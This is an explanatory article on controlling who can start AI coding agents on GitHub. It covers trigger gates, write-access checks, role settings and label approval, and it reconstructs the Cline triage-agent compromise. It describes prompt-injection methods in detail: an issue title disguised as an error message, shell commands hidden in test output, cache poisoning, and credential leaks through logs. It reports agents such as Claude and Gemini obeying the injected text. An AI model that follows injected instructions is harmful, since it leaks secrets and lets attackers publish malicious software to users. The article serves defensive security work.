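# Trigger authorization: controlling who can start an AI agent

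## What starts an AI agent, and what does a trigger gate check?

Trigger authorization means deciding who may start an AI agent, based on identity, role or approval. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a shell, an email account or a code repository, to carry out a task. It runs only when an event, called a trigger, starts it. The trigger can be a chat message, an incoming email, a new bug report or a timer. Some owners let anyone trigger their agents. Others use a trigger gate, which checks whether an event is allowed to start the agent before the model runs.

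Owners have reason to care who can start an agent, because outsiders (people or programs to whom the owner has granted no special rights) write much of what agents are meant to read. A support agent reads customers' emails, and a bug-sorting agent reads strangers' complaints. Accepting text from outsiders makes these agents useful, but it also lets attackers send them text, and the agents may hold passwords or be able to publish software.

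### From event to effect

Sorting bug reports is a common first job for an agent. On GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, people report bugs and request features by opening an "issue" in the project's repository. If the repository is public, anyone with an account can open one. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that handles these issues as they arrive.

A short file, called a workflow, specifies that the job starts when someone opens or reopens an issue. If there is a gate, it then allows or refuses the event. Once the run starts, the model reads the issue, looks through the code and other issues, and works out what sort of report it has. Then it calls its tools. The model has permission only to read, so it must request any change, and the workflow accepts only requests to comment on the issue or add a label from a fixed list of seven ("bug", "documentation"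 and so on). The run ends after five minutes, finished or not, and leaves a comment and perhaps a label.

The gate's position, ahead of the model, gives it its main strength. It is ordinary code. GitHub's *Example* of an automated maintenance agent includes a check that looks up the author's standing in the project and skips the run if that standing appears on a list. No language model takes part, so the wording of the comment has no effect on the result. (That particular check skips owners, members and collaborators, since the agent's job there is to moderate everyone else. A gate can face either way.)

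In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found that a workflow's start condition can determine whether an attack on its AI agent succeeds. They attacked live GitHub workflows in their own repositories, one of which used Anthropic's model Claude to repair failing tests. Their proposed code change contained a test whose error message held shell commands disguised as routine deployment steps. When they sent it from the repository owner's account, the attack worked in all five attempts, and Claude moved the project's release marker onto code that nobody had reviewed. When they sent the same malicious text from an outsider's account, with the same model in place, the job never ran. Its start condition relied on a field that GitHub leaves empty for changes coming from an outsider's copy of the repository.

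### Identity, role and approval

A trigger gate checks who someone is and what they may do, which security engineers treat as separate questions. The first check is authentication, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". The second is authorization, which one NIST definition describes as verifying that "a requested action or service is approved for a specific entity". GitHub authenticates people when they log in, but the repository's owner decides what they may do, so a valid login doesn't show that someone is authorized. A gate can therefore fail by accepting an impostor as a colleague, or by correctly identifying a stranger and letting them in anyway.

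Gates come in three kinds. An identity gate checks the sender against a list, usually an allowlist, and admits only the identities on it. For example, the owner of a personal assistant might list a single phone number.

A role gate checks a person's role in the project instead of looking for their name on a list. According to Copilot Academy's *Agentic Workflows Developer Guide*, GitHub's system for building these agents lets people with the admin, maintainer or write role trigger a run by default. The owner does not have to maintain a separate list as people join and leave the project. But the default also prevents outsiders who report bugs from triggering a run, so an owner who wants the triage agent to respond to their reports has to loosen it.

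With an approval gate, a person decides on each run. GitHub can hold a run triggered by an external contributor until a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) approves it. Isbarov and colleagues point out that until then the agent cannot leak a credential, reach a corrupted judgment or spend money, because it never executes. Approval does nothing to constrain the agent once it runs, or to clean up the text it reads. The gate also means that the agent's review is no longer automatic, since a person has to look first. Its advantage over other kinds of gate is that the approver can read the event's contents before deciding, whereas a check on identity or role covers only the sender. The value of this depends on whether the approver actually reads them.

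Owners can combine the kinds. GitHub offers approval and filtering by sender among the settings of the same trigger.

### Why the model cannot do the gate's job

An open trigger risks more than wasted computing time because models can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from a stranger's. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text written to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of the owner's. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into saying something embarrassing. Developers who confuse the two may dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem, even though it puts their own users' data at risk.

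In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent for prompt injection. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. In a database, a parameterised query marks the user's input as data, so the engine can't execute it, whatever it contains. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. It takes in one sequence of text and predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from everything before it.

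Chat systems tag each stretch of text as the owner's instructions, a user's message, the output of a tool or the model's own reasoning, and developers train models to give some tags more weight than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such tags as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The best evidence for why comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each tag in turn and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the trace that the tag itself leaves. When they ran it on a conversation about gardening, its results depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the tags. It gave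 the model's reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user text.

This carries over to attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but another of their experiments bears on cause. They planted forged reasoning written in the target model's style, then rephrased it to remove the style but keep the argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

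Training has nonetheless made these attacks much harder. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's model Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), writing after 6,000 attempts to inject an AI assistant had failed, accepted that the training appears effective but still advised against any deployment where an injection could do irreversible damage. His caution is warranted because, if the attempts were independent trials, 6,000 straight failures would still be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true success rate as high as about one in 2,000. At that rate, a thousand further attempts would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one success. This estimate also wouldn't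 apply to a more skilful attacker.

### What a steered agent can do

An attacker who steers a model gains nothing unless the agent has permissions the attacker can use. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at a timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, regardless of the user's own authority, and the billing information was lost. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler serves two masters, carries some authority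 from each, and "has no way to keep them apart".

Hardy's solution was to make the compiler write the user's output with a permission that the user supplied. David C doubts that an equally complete solution exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". He passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. GitHub's triage agent comes close to meeting this standard. A stranger who steers it into posting a comment gains little, because the stranger could have posted one anyway. Steering an agent that can issue refunds could gain the stranger much more. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, observes that if the software carries out any well-formed refund the model requests, it lets a component that attackers can influence decide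 who gets paid. Permission to start an agent is therefore separate from permission for each action the agent then takes.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An email assistant has all three, and an attacker can email it to ask for the password-reset messages. The triage agent on a public repository reads untrusted issues and posts public comments, but it has access to little private data. It would have all three if it were connected to the owner's private repositories. A gate reduces the exposure to untrusted content by closing one of the routes through which that content reaches the agent. The trifecta does not cover every harm. Isbarov and colleagues got code-reviewing agents to pass over a planted security flaw,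 which required neither private data nor a way to send it out.

### Three chances, multiplied

These pieces fit into a simple model. For a hostile event from an outsider,

P(harm) = P(the event starts a run) × P(the model is steered, given a run) × P(damage, given a steered model).

A trigger gate acts on the first factor, and model training acts on the second. Run-time limits, which restrict a running agent's tools, credentials, network access and permitted outputs, act on the third. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every stranger's issue starts a run, one hostile issue in fifty steers the model, and half of the steered runs can do damage. A hostile issue then causes harm one time in a hundred. A gate that stops 99 of every 100 hostile issues lowers that to one in ten thousand, as would a hundredfold reduction in either of the other factors. If any factor is zero, the product is zero,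 so much of the argument about trigger gates is about which factor an owner can bring close to zero, and with what trade-offs.

Published attack rates usually cover only some of the steps an attack needs to succeed. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the cheaper models attempted a forbidden action in 60% of trials on average and the flagship models in 19%. The test started every run and blocked every real effect, so those figures measure only how often the models were steered. It also isn't safe to multiply rates from separate studies to estimate the overall risk, because an attacker who can get past a gate, for instance by stealing a maintainer's account, probably also writes better injections than the average stranger.

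The formula leaves out the cost of the run itself. Isbarov and colleagues submitted proposed changes with descriptions as long as GitHub permits. The owner paid $1.11 when the model did the long-winded work requested in the description, and $0.32 even when it refused. Removing the agent's tools did not prevent the charge, but a gate prevents it for the senders it blocks.

A second route to harm starts with a legitimate trigger. For example, a maintainer asks the agent to summarise the week's new issues, or a timer set by the owner starts the same job. The gate correctly allows the run, and the agent then reads text written by strangers. Willison's example of a user who asks for a summary of a booby-trapped web page works the same way. On this route, the first factor becomes the chance that a trusted run takes in an outsider's text, and checking who started the run doesn't lower that chance.

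## How do coding agents on GitHub decide whose request to run?

Many coding agents on GitHub run inside GitHub Actions, the site's system for automating work on a repository. An owner can place a trigger gate at several points there. Some agent tools include a gate, and others leave the owner to write one.

### From event to runner

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, explain that an event starts a workflow of one or more jobs, each of which runs on a machine called a runner. A job's steps run in order, and each step either executes commands or uses an "action", a reusable package that often comes from someone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish actions that start their coding agents, so an owner can add an agent to a repository with a few lines in a workflow file.

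When someone comments on an issue, the workflow receives the text of the comment and the commenter's username and standing in the project. A gate can use the username and standing to decide whether to run the agent. The text often goes straight into the agent's prompt.

The job also has credentials. GitHub creates a token that the job uses to read or change the repository. The workflow file sets the token's permissions, and the token expires when the job ends. A workflow can also pass secrets to its steps. These are credentials that the owner stores with the repository, such as the key for a paid model API or the password for publishing a release. Many secrets keep working long after the run, so a thief can use them later and elsewhere.

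### Which events can an outsider cause?

Besides opening an issue, an outsider on a public repository can comment or propose a code change. They propose the change through a pull request from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. Either of two events can start a workflow when a pull request arrives. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a study by the cloud-security company Wiz, sorts the events that outsiders can cause by whether the run has access to secrets.

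| Event | What the outsider does | Secrets available to the run? |
|---|---|---|
| `issues` | Opens an issue | Yes |
| `issue_comment` | Comments on an issue or a pull request | Yes |
| `pull_request` | Proposes a change from a fork | No |
| `pull_request_target` | Proposes a change from a fork | Yes |

Wiz also puts discussions, and comments on particular lines of a pull request, in the group that runs with secrets.

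GitHub withholds secrets from `pull_request` workflows when the pull request comes from a fork. The model's key is usually one of those secrets, so an agent started this way usually can't call the model. An owner who wants automatic reviews of outsiders' code may therefore switch to `pull_request_target`, which supplies the secrets. Anthropic's *Security* page advises these owners not to load the outsider's code into the agent's main working directory. If the agent needs the proposed files, the owner can put the project's own code in that directory and the outsider's version in a subdirectory.

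### The write-access check in Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions

Anthropic's claude-code-action and OpenAI's codex-action both have a built-in authorization check that tests whether the account that caused the event has write access to the repository. This threshold is sensible for a coding agent because people with write access can already change the code, and an agent that can do the same gives them little new power.

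As of June 2026, Anthropic's action accepts requests only from people with write access by default, and it refuses bots. The setting `allowed_non_write_users` exempts listed usernames from the write-access requirement, or all people if it is set to an asterisk. Anthropic marks the setting as risky and recommends it only for workflows with very narrow permissions, such as one that can only label issues. When the setting is used, the action tries to remove secrets from the environment of any command that Claude starts, and on suitably equipped Linux runners it isolates those commands from other processes. Anthropic says these measures reduce the risk from prompt injection but don't eliminate it.

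Automated checks can also warn owners about this setting. OctavianGuzu (2026), in *Add non-write users check workflow*, added a check for Anthropic that looks for pull requests introducing or changing the setting and posts a comment asking for a security review. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* describes a similar check that alerts only when the value is an asterisk. Its table of settings lists `org-members` as a low-risk value that admits members of the organisation. However, Anthropic documents only usernames and the asterisk, so an owner who writes `org-members` may be allowlisting whoever has that username.

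A separate setting, `allowed_bots`, lists the GitHub Apps (programs that act on GitHub under their own accounts) that can skip the permission check. These bots do not need write access, and the repository's owner does not need to have installed them. If the value is an asterisk and the workflow listens for new issues on a public repository, anyone can create an App and use it to start Claude with their own prompt. Anthropic recommends naming each bot instead, but a named bot can still let an outsider start Claude if the check relies on the name alone.

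Anthropic also publishes a lower-level action, claude-code-base-action, which runs the same agent but does not check who triggered the event. Anyone who builds on it has to add that check themselves.

OpenAI also limits codex-action to people with write access by default, according to its *Codex GitHub Action* as of September 2026. The `allow-users` setting adds others by username, or everyone if it is set to an asterisk. As an example of what can follow, OpenAI's *Security* guidance describes a burst of issues about Bitcoin mining in an unrelated project, opened by people who want the owner's agent to do their work at the owner's expense.

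OpenAI has tightened the rule for bots. In October 2025, its *Codex GitHub Action* had a switch, `allow-bots`, that let any GitHub App or bot account skip the write-access check. By September 2026, the switch covered only GitHub's own automation account, and owners had to list any other bot by name in a new setting that does not accept an asterisk as a wildcard. OpenAI added that setting after Wiz showed that outsiders could use the old switch to get past the check.

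OpenAI lets any GitHub user trigger its coding agent, Codex, for some tasks. Wang and colleagues examine a workflow that labels new issues in the Codex repository. It sets `allow-users` to an asterisk, which allows everyone, and puts each issue's title and body into the prompt. Codex replies with a list of labels, and a separate job applies them. Wang and colleagues consider the design vulnerable because whoever opens an issue can influence both the agent and, through its reply, the script that runs afterwards. In their simplified version, the script can only add labels, so an attacker would gain little from influencing it.

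### Actions that leave the check to the owner

Among the popular actions that Wiz reviewed, only claude-code-action and codex-action checked who triggered them. Those without a check included Google's run-gemini-cli, GitHub's ai-inference and Anthropic's claude-code-security-review. Wang and colleagues found a setting for controlling who may start the action in 21 of the 1,033 actions they examined.

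The risk of a missing gate depends on what the action can do. GitHub's ai-inference sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. By default, it cannot write files, run shell commands or push code. In a tutorial, GitHub uses it to check whether each new bug report contains enough information, and to ask for more if it doesn't. That job needs a trigger open to anyone who files a report, and an attacker who steers the model can mainly influence its reply.

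Google's run-gemini-cli has no gate either, but Wiz lists file writing and pushing code among its default abilities. Wiz also showed that an outsider could extract credentials from a simple triage workflow built on it. The workflow logged in to Google Cloud before starting the agent, which left a file of credentials on the runner. Wiz opened an issue requesting what looked like an inventory for a changelog. Gemini refused to create the new issue Wiz requested, but it printed the inventory, including the credentials, in the workflow's log. A rule requiring write access would have prevented an outsider's issue from starting that run.

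Google's documentation leaves the decision to the workflow's author. The settings reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *run-gemini-cli* (2025) cover things like the prompt, login details and software version, but not who may trigger a run. In April 2026, *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* recommended that a maintainer start each review by hand and that workflows avoid running on forks. It also describes a variable that the owner sets to mark the workspace as trusted. The variable has the same value in a workflow that reads only colleagues' work and in one that has been hardened to read strangers' issues, so it can't be used to distinguish between callers.

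### A stranger's comment and a maintainer's comment

When an action doesn't check who triggered it, the repository owner can add that check as a condition in the workflow file. Flutter, an open-source project for building apps, does this for Gemini in its *Gemini Dispatch* workflow.

Suppose that a stranger and a maintainer each comment on a line of code in a pull request, and that both write "@gemini-cli /review". GitHub starts the workflow for both of them, because it listens for new review comments from anyone. The workflow's main job, `dispatch`, has a condition that GitHub evaluates before assigning a runner. Both comments come from human accounts and begin with the right words, so they pass those parts of the condition. They part at this line, shown here without the portion that handles whole reviews:

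```
contains(fromJSON('["OWNER", "MEMBER", "COLLABORATOR"]'), github.event.comment.author_association)
```

GitHub gives every comment an `author_association` value that describes how the commenter relates to the repository. The maintainer's value is `MEMBER`, which is in the list. The stranger's is `NONE`, so the condition is false and GitHub skips the job.

When GitHub skips `dispatch` for a stranger's comment, it also skips all the jobs that call Gemini, because they depend on `dispatch`. The workflow has a job that posts an apology when something fails, but a skipped job doesn't count as a failure, so the stranger gets no reply. The only job that can still run is a debugging job, which runs for anybody's comment if the maintainers have switched it on. It prints the event's details to the log and never calls the model.

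The maintainer's request starts `dispatch` on a runner. It identifies the command as a review, saves any text after "/review" as extra context for the model, and posts a comment acknowledging the request. It then hands over to another workflow, which starts Gemini and inherits the repository's secrets. If the maintainer had written "/approve", the next job would also have had permission to change the repository's contents.

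Under the same condition, a new pull request gets an automatic review if it comes from the project's own repository, but not if it comes from a fork. Gemini therefore reviews an outsider's code only after someone with the right standing asks it to, and it then reads the outsider's text in a run that a trusted person started.

Flutter's check runs slightly earlier than the ones in claude-code-action and codex-action. Those two actions run theirs as a step inside a job, so a refused request still uses a runner briefly.

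The conditions also test for different things. `MEMBER` means that someone belongs to the organisation that owns the repository, not that they have write access. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, an organisation's owners can set a base permission for every member. If that permission only allows reading, a member could pass Flutter's condition and start an agent that can do more in the repository than they can. This makes no difference in a small project where every member writes code, but in a large company the condition could admit thousands of people without write access.

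Wiz recommends the same three values for comment triggers on any action that lacks its own check. An owner who copies the line needs to adapt it to the event that triggers the workflow, because GitHub stores the author's association in one field for a new issue and in another for a comment. The comment version would refuse everyone, including maintainers, on a workflow that starts when an issue opens.

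### The role setting in GitHub Agentic Workflows

With GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system behind the triage agent described earlier, the owner doesn't have to write this condition. The owner describes the job in plain language and adds some settings, and a compiler produces an ordinary workflow with the checks built in. In December 2025, *Security Best Practices*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, gave the default roles as admin, maintainer and write. An owner can restrict the list to admins and maintainers for sensitive work, or remove the restriction with the value `all`, which GitHub Next describes as high risk in public repositories. The syntax reference, *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, also describes a separate list of bots that may start a run whatever their role.

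The compiler adds the role check to events such as new issues, pull requests and pushes of code. If the person who triggered the event lacks the required role, the system cancels the run and records a warning. Timers don't get the check because no outsider starts them. Runs that start when another workflow finishes don't get it either, although an outsider's pull request might have started that workflow. For those runs, the compiler instead adds a condition that blocks any that came from a fork or another repository.

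Pull requests go through an additional check. As of June 2026, according to GitHub's *Triggers* reference, the workflow blocks pull requests from all forks by default. It compares the source repository's ID number with its own, so renaming a repository does not affect the result. An owner can allow forks from a particular organisation, or all forks.

An owner who wants a triage agent to read outsiders' issues has to change the role setting and also turn off a content filter. As of September 2026, this filter is on by default in public repositories and hides content written by anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator from the agent. If it stays on, the agent may start on a stranger's issue and be unable to fetch it. The agent's job has read-only access and gets no repository secrets unless the owner adds them, so letting outsiders trigger it is less dangerous than it would be in the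 Gemini workflow that Wiz tested.

GitHub's *Frontmatter* reference, as of October 2026, also describes a middle option between open and closed, which limits how often one person can start a workflow. The owner sets a maximum of one to ten runs within a period of up to three hours. People with write access or higher are exempt by default. The limit would keep one stranger from flooding a triage agent with requests, but it wouldn't filter the content of the first request, and someone with many accounts would get a separate allowance for each.

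### Labels as a gate

Labels let a trusted person start an agent on an outsider's issue. An outsider can open an issue and write whatever they like in it, but the agent doesn't run until someone on the project has looked at the issue and added a particular label. GitHub Agentic Workflows supports this with a trigger that names the label.

Starting an agent with a label works with codex-action's default because the person who adds the label triggers the event, so the action checks that person's access rather than the issue author's. If an action has no check of its own, anyone who can add the label can start the agent. That may include more people than the owner expects, because GitHub has a role that lets people manage and label issues and pull requests without write access. An owner who wants each run approved by someone with write access needs to check the labeller's access separately.

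OpenAI presents labelling as a form of manual approval, but cautions against relying on it alone. Pull requests can contain HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but a model can read. A maintainer might read all the visible text, find nothing wrong and still start the agent on hidden instructions.

### GitHub's approval of runs from new contributors

GitHub's approval requirement for outside contributors is older than these agents. In April 2021, GitHub (2021) began requiring someone with write access to approve workflow runs on pull requests from first-time contributors. In July, GitHub (2021) gave maintainers more control over when the requirement applies. According to *How workflow run approvals work*, GitHub introduced the requirement mainly because cryptominers were using pull requests to get free computing time.

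Guideflow's *How to require approval for fork pull request workflows from first-time contributors* lists approval for first-time contributors as the default for new repositories. Owners can extend the requirement to all outside contributors. The loosest option, also shown in the walkthrough, requires approval only for people who are new to both GitHub and the project.

According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, the maintainer should open the list of changed files and inspect the proposal before clicking a button to approve the run. GitHub asks them to be especially careful about changes to the workflow files, which determine what the run will do. If nobody approves a run within 30 days, GitHub deletes it.

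This gate is a poor match for the risks of an agent. It applies to pull requests from forks, so it doesn't hold back runs that start from an issue or an issue comment. According to *How workflow run approvals work*, `pull_request_target` workflows also run regardless of the approval setting. Most of the events GitHub holds already run without secrets, while an outsider can trigger the more dangerous ones immediately. The gate made sense for stopping cryptominers, who wanted the runner itself, but it offers much less protection to an owner whose agent holds a model key and answers comments.

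In GitHub Agentic Workflows, an owner can use the `manual-approval` setting to require a person's approval before the agent starts. The setting ties the workflow to a protected environment, and each run waits for approval from one of the reviewers the owner has named for that environment. Because the setting applies to the workflow rather than to pull requests from forks, it can also cover runs started by a stranger's issue, provided that a reviewer is willing to look at every one.

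## What happened when any GitHub user could start Cline's agent?

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that runs as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort issues opened in its GitHub repository, and they let any GitHub user start the agent. Less than two months later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline. Enough is publicly known about these events to work out what restricting who could start the agent would have changed.

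### Why Cline opened the trigger

Cline's agent was meant to automate the first response to each issue and reduce maintainers' work, according to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), the security researcher's account of finding the flaw. The agent ran on Anthropic's claude-code-action, which by default checks that a user has write access. That check would have shut out most of the people who report bugs, so Cline set `allowed_non_write_users` to `*`, which let any GitHub user start the agent.

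Anthropic's *Security* page already carried the warning about this setting by 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent. But *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) points out that Anthropic also published an example workflow for sorting issues that used the asterisk. A comment beside it said the setting was "Required for issue triage workflow" if people without write access open issues. Anthropic's repository for Claude Code had the same setting. Cline's maintainers may not have worked from the example, but anyone who did would have opened the trigger to all GitHub users without seeing the warning.

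Cline restricted the job's GitHub token and kept its publishing credentials out of the workflow. But it also gave Claude a shell and tools for writing files and fetching web pages, so anyone who steered the model could run any command on the runner.

### The same pattern in PromptPwnd

Earlier that December, the security company Aikido had described this combination under the name PromptPwnd. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that an outsider's text enters the prompt, the model treats it as instructions, and the agent's tools then leak secrets or alter the repository. Aikido said at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with this weakness.

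Aikido demonstrated the problem on a private copy of the repository for Google's Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues. Using test credentials, Aikido submitted an issue with hidden instructions, and Gemini wrote its model key and GitHub token into the text of the issue. The agent could only run commands that printed text or viewed, edited or commented on issues, but these were enough to publish a secret. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

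Daelman called the asterisk setting in claude-code-action "extremely dangerous". In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start a workflow with this setting could almost always leak a privileged GitHub token. This held even when Claude fetched the attacker's text with a tool instead of receiving it in the prompt, so keeping issue titles out of the prompt would not have made Cline's agent safe.

In its demonstration, Aikido took secrets that the agent's own job contained. By that measure, Cline's workflow looked less exposed than Google's, because the main secret in the job was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. Khan found a route from that job to credentials it had never contained.

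### From an issue title to publishing credentials

The workflow copied each new issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that resembled an error message and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's repository because, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains, GitHub makes changes in a fork reachable through the parent project's address. Installing a package can run a bundled script, so the attacker's code would run before Claude could inspect it. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, and Claude complied in every attempt.

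An attacker who got this far controlled a runner with little worth stealing, but could use it to tamper with the repository's cache, where workflows store downloaded packages for later runs to reuse. Any workflow that runs on a project's main branch can read and write this cache, even if its file never mentions caching. The triage job couldn't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache passes 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then store altered packages under the same names. GitHub used to delete the excess once a day, but in November 2025 it began doing so immediately, which made it possible to do all this in a single run.

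At about 2 a.m. UTC each night, another Cline workflow built and published a test version. It loaded packages from the shared cache, so it would run the attacker's code. It also held credentials for npm (the main registry of JavaScript packages) and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions. Restricting who could start this workflow would have made no difference, because a timer started it, as Cline intended.

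The credentials also worked for production versions. The marketplaces tie a credential to a publisher, and Cline used one publisher for its test and production extensions. On npm, it released both versions under one package name. A stranger who opened a single issue could therefore become able to send an update to Cline's users, at a time when the company was celebrating five million installs.

### Disclosure, and a token that still worked

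Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan sent further messages on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within about half an hour. Cline also stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache and began replacing credentials.

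By then, someone else had used the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January (UTC), an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation account had opened the issue in Cline's repository, with a title very like Khan's. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". This was 12 days before Khan's post, but Khan had been testing on a publicly visible copy of the repository, and Bargury thinks the attacker probably found the method there. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after disclosure, but Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow by then, so that date fits only the release.

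Two later signs suggest that the attack worked. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflows failed in a way characteristic of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published. On 10 February, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had still-valid npm and marketplace credentials for Cline. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its old publishing credentials and that an audit had found no unauthorized releases up to 9 February.

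Cline was mistaken about one credential. On 17 February, it wrote to Khan that during the replacement on 9 February, "The wrong token was deleted, and the exposed one remained active." At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone had used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program on npm. Cline had told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that rule applied only to its own release process, and anyone with a working npm token can publish without going through that process.

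Khan's account and Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), agree on the time of the release, the use of a compromised token and the one file that changed. But the advisory doesn't explain how the token was stolen, and it mentions neither the agent nor the issue. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody had publicly confirmed how the theft happened. The scripts that the malicious package downloaded might have settled the question, but Bargury could not recover them. The injected title, the cache failures a few days later and the email about working credentials make the triage agent by far the most likely route, but the link between the issue and the stolen token is still an inference.

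### What the release installed

Version 2.3.0 contained one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Cline's program file was identical to the one in the previous version, and the attack didn't affect the editor extensions. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a monitoring system run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the altered one as deprecated at 11:30.

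Likhith describes OpenClaw as a persistent backdoor because its background service can run commands and survives a restart. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the release neither installed nor started that service. This fits the added instruction, which only installs the package. Likhith also cites a serious vulnerability in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the instruction fetched the latest version, which should not have had that vulnerability.

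The advisory rates the incident as low severity, which fits what reached users' machines, an unwanted but legitimate program. Bargury objects that the severity "is as high as it gets", a better description of the access the attacker had gained. As SafeDep points out, the same added line could have delivered software that steals passwords.

The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from Likhith, and The Hacker News (2026) and others repeat it. Some of those downloads were made by automated systems. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a 2014 explanation of its statistics, says the count includes downloads by build servers, mirrors and robots that download every package for analysis. A mirror can also make the count too low if it downloads a version once and then supplies it to many computers.

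The figure of 4,000 downloads in eight hours is plausible, since it looks like ordinary traffic for Cline. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News. The uptick confirms that the added instruction ran on real machines, but it doesn't show how many.

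### Which change would have stopped it?

Letting only users with write access start the agent, giving the agent no shell, or using a separate build cache would probably have been enough to prevent the theft of the token. Revoking the token promptly would have prevented the release but not the theft.

Keeping claude-code-action's default check on who can start the agent would have stopped the attack at the earliest point. The issue of 28 January would not have started Cline's agent, because an outsider opened it. Cline couldn't have counted on Claude to refuse the injected instructions, since it had followed them in all of Khan's tests. On 12 January, RyotaK reported that an attacker could bypass the default check by opening an issue through a GitHub App, and Anthropic fixed the flaw on 16 January. The attack on Cline came after that fix and from an ordinary user account.

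Cline could have kept the agent available for strangers' issues by requiring a maintainer to add a label before each run. That would probably have stopped the attack, since the suspicious instruction was in plain view in the title. The attacker also replaced the title after five minutes, but for the attack to work with a label requirement, the original title would have had to stay up until a maintainer added the label.

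Without a shell, Claude could not have installed the package, and Khan's route to the cache depended on running code on the runner. Khan recommends limiting a triage agent to reading files and making a few necessary GitHub calls, which would still have let any GitHub user start Cline's agent. Limiting tools is a less certain protection than restricting who can start the agent, because it relies on the remaining tools being harmless. RyotaK showed that even GitHub's command for viewing an issue could send a secret to an attacker's server, because it accepts a web address in place of an issue number. By June 2026, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run arbitrary commands. A leak through a narrow tool would most likely have exposed Cline's Anthropic key but not its publishing credentials.

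If the nightly workflow had not used the shared cache, the attacker would still have taken over the triage job but could not have reached the publishing credentials this way. Khan estimates that this change would have added a few minutes of build time. Of all the changes, it would have interfered least with the agent's work. It was also easy to overlook, because the agent's workflow file had a restricted token, no publishing credentials and no mention of a cache.

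Revoking the right token on 9 February would have blocked the release on 17 February. The thief probably already had working credentials before 9 February but, according to Cline's audit, did not publish with them. Replacing the token earlier would not have helped unless Cline also fixed the agent and the cache, because a later nightly run could have exposed the new token. To prevent the theft, Cline needed to act on Khan's first report, which arrived 27 days before the attack.

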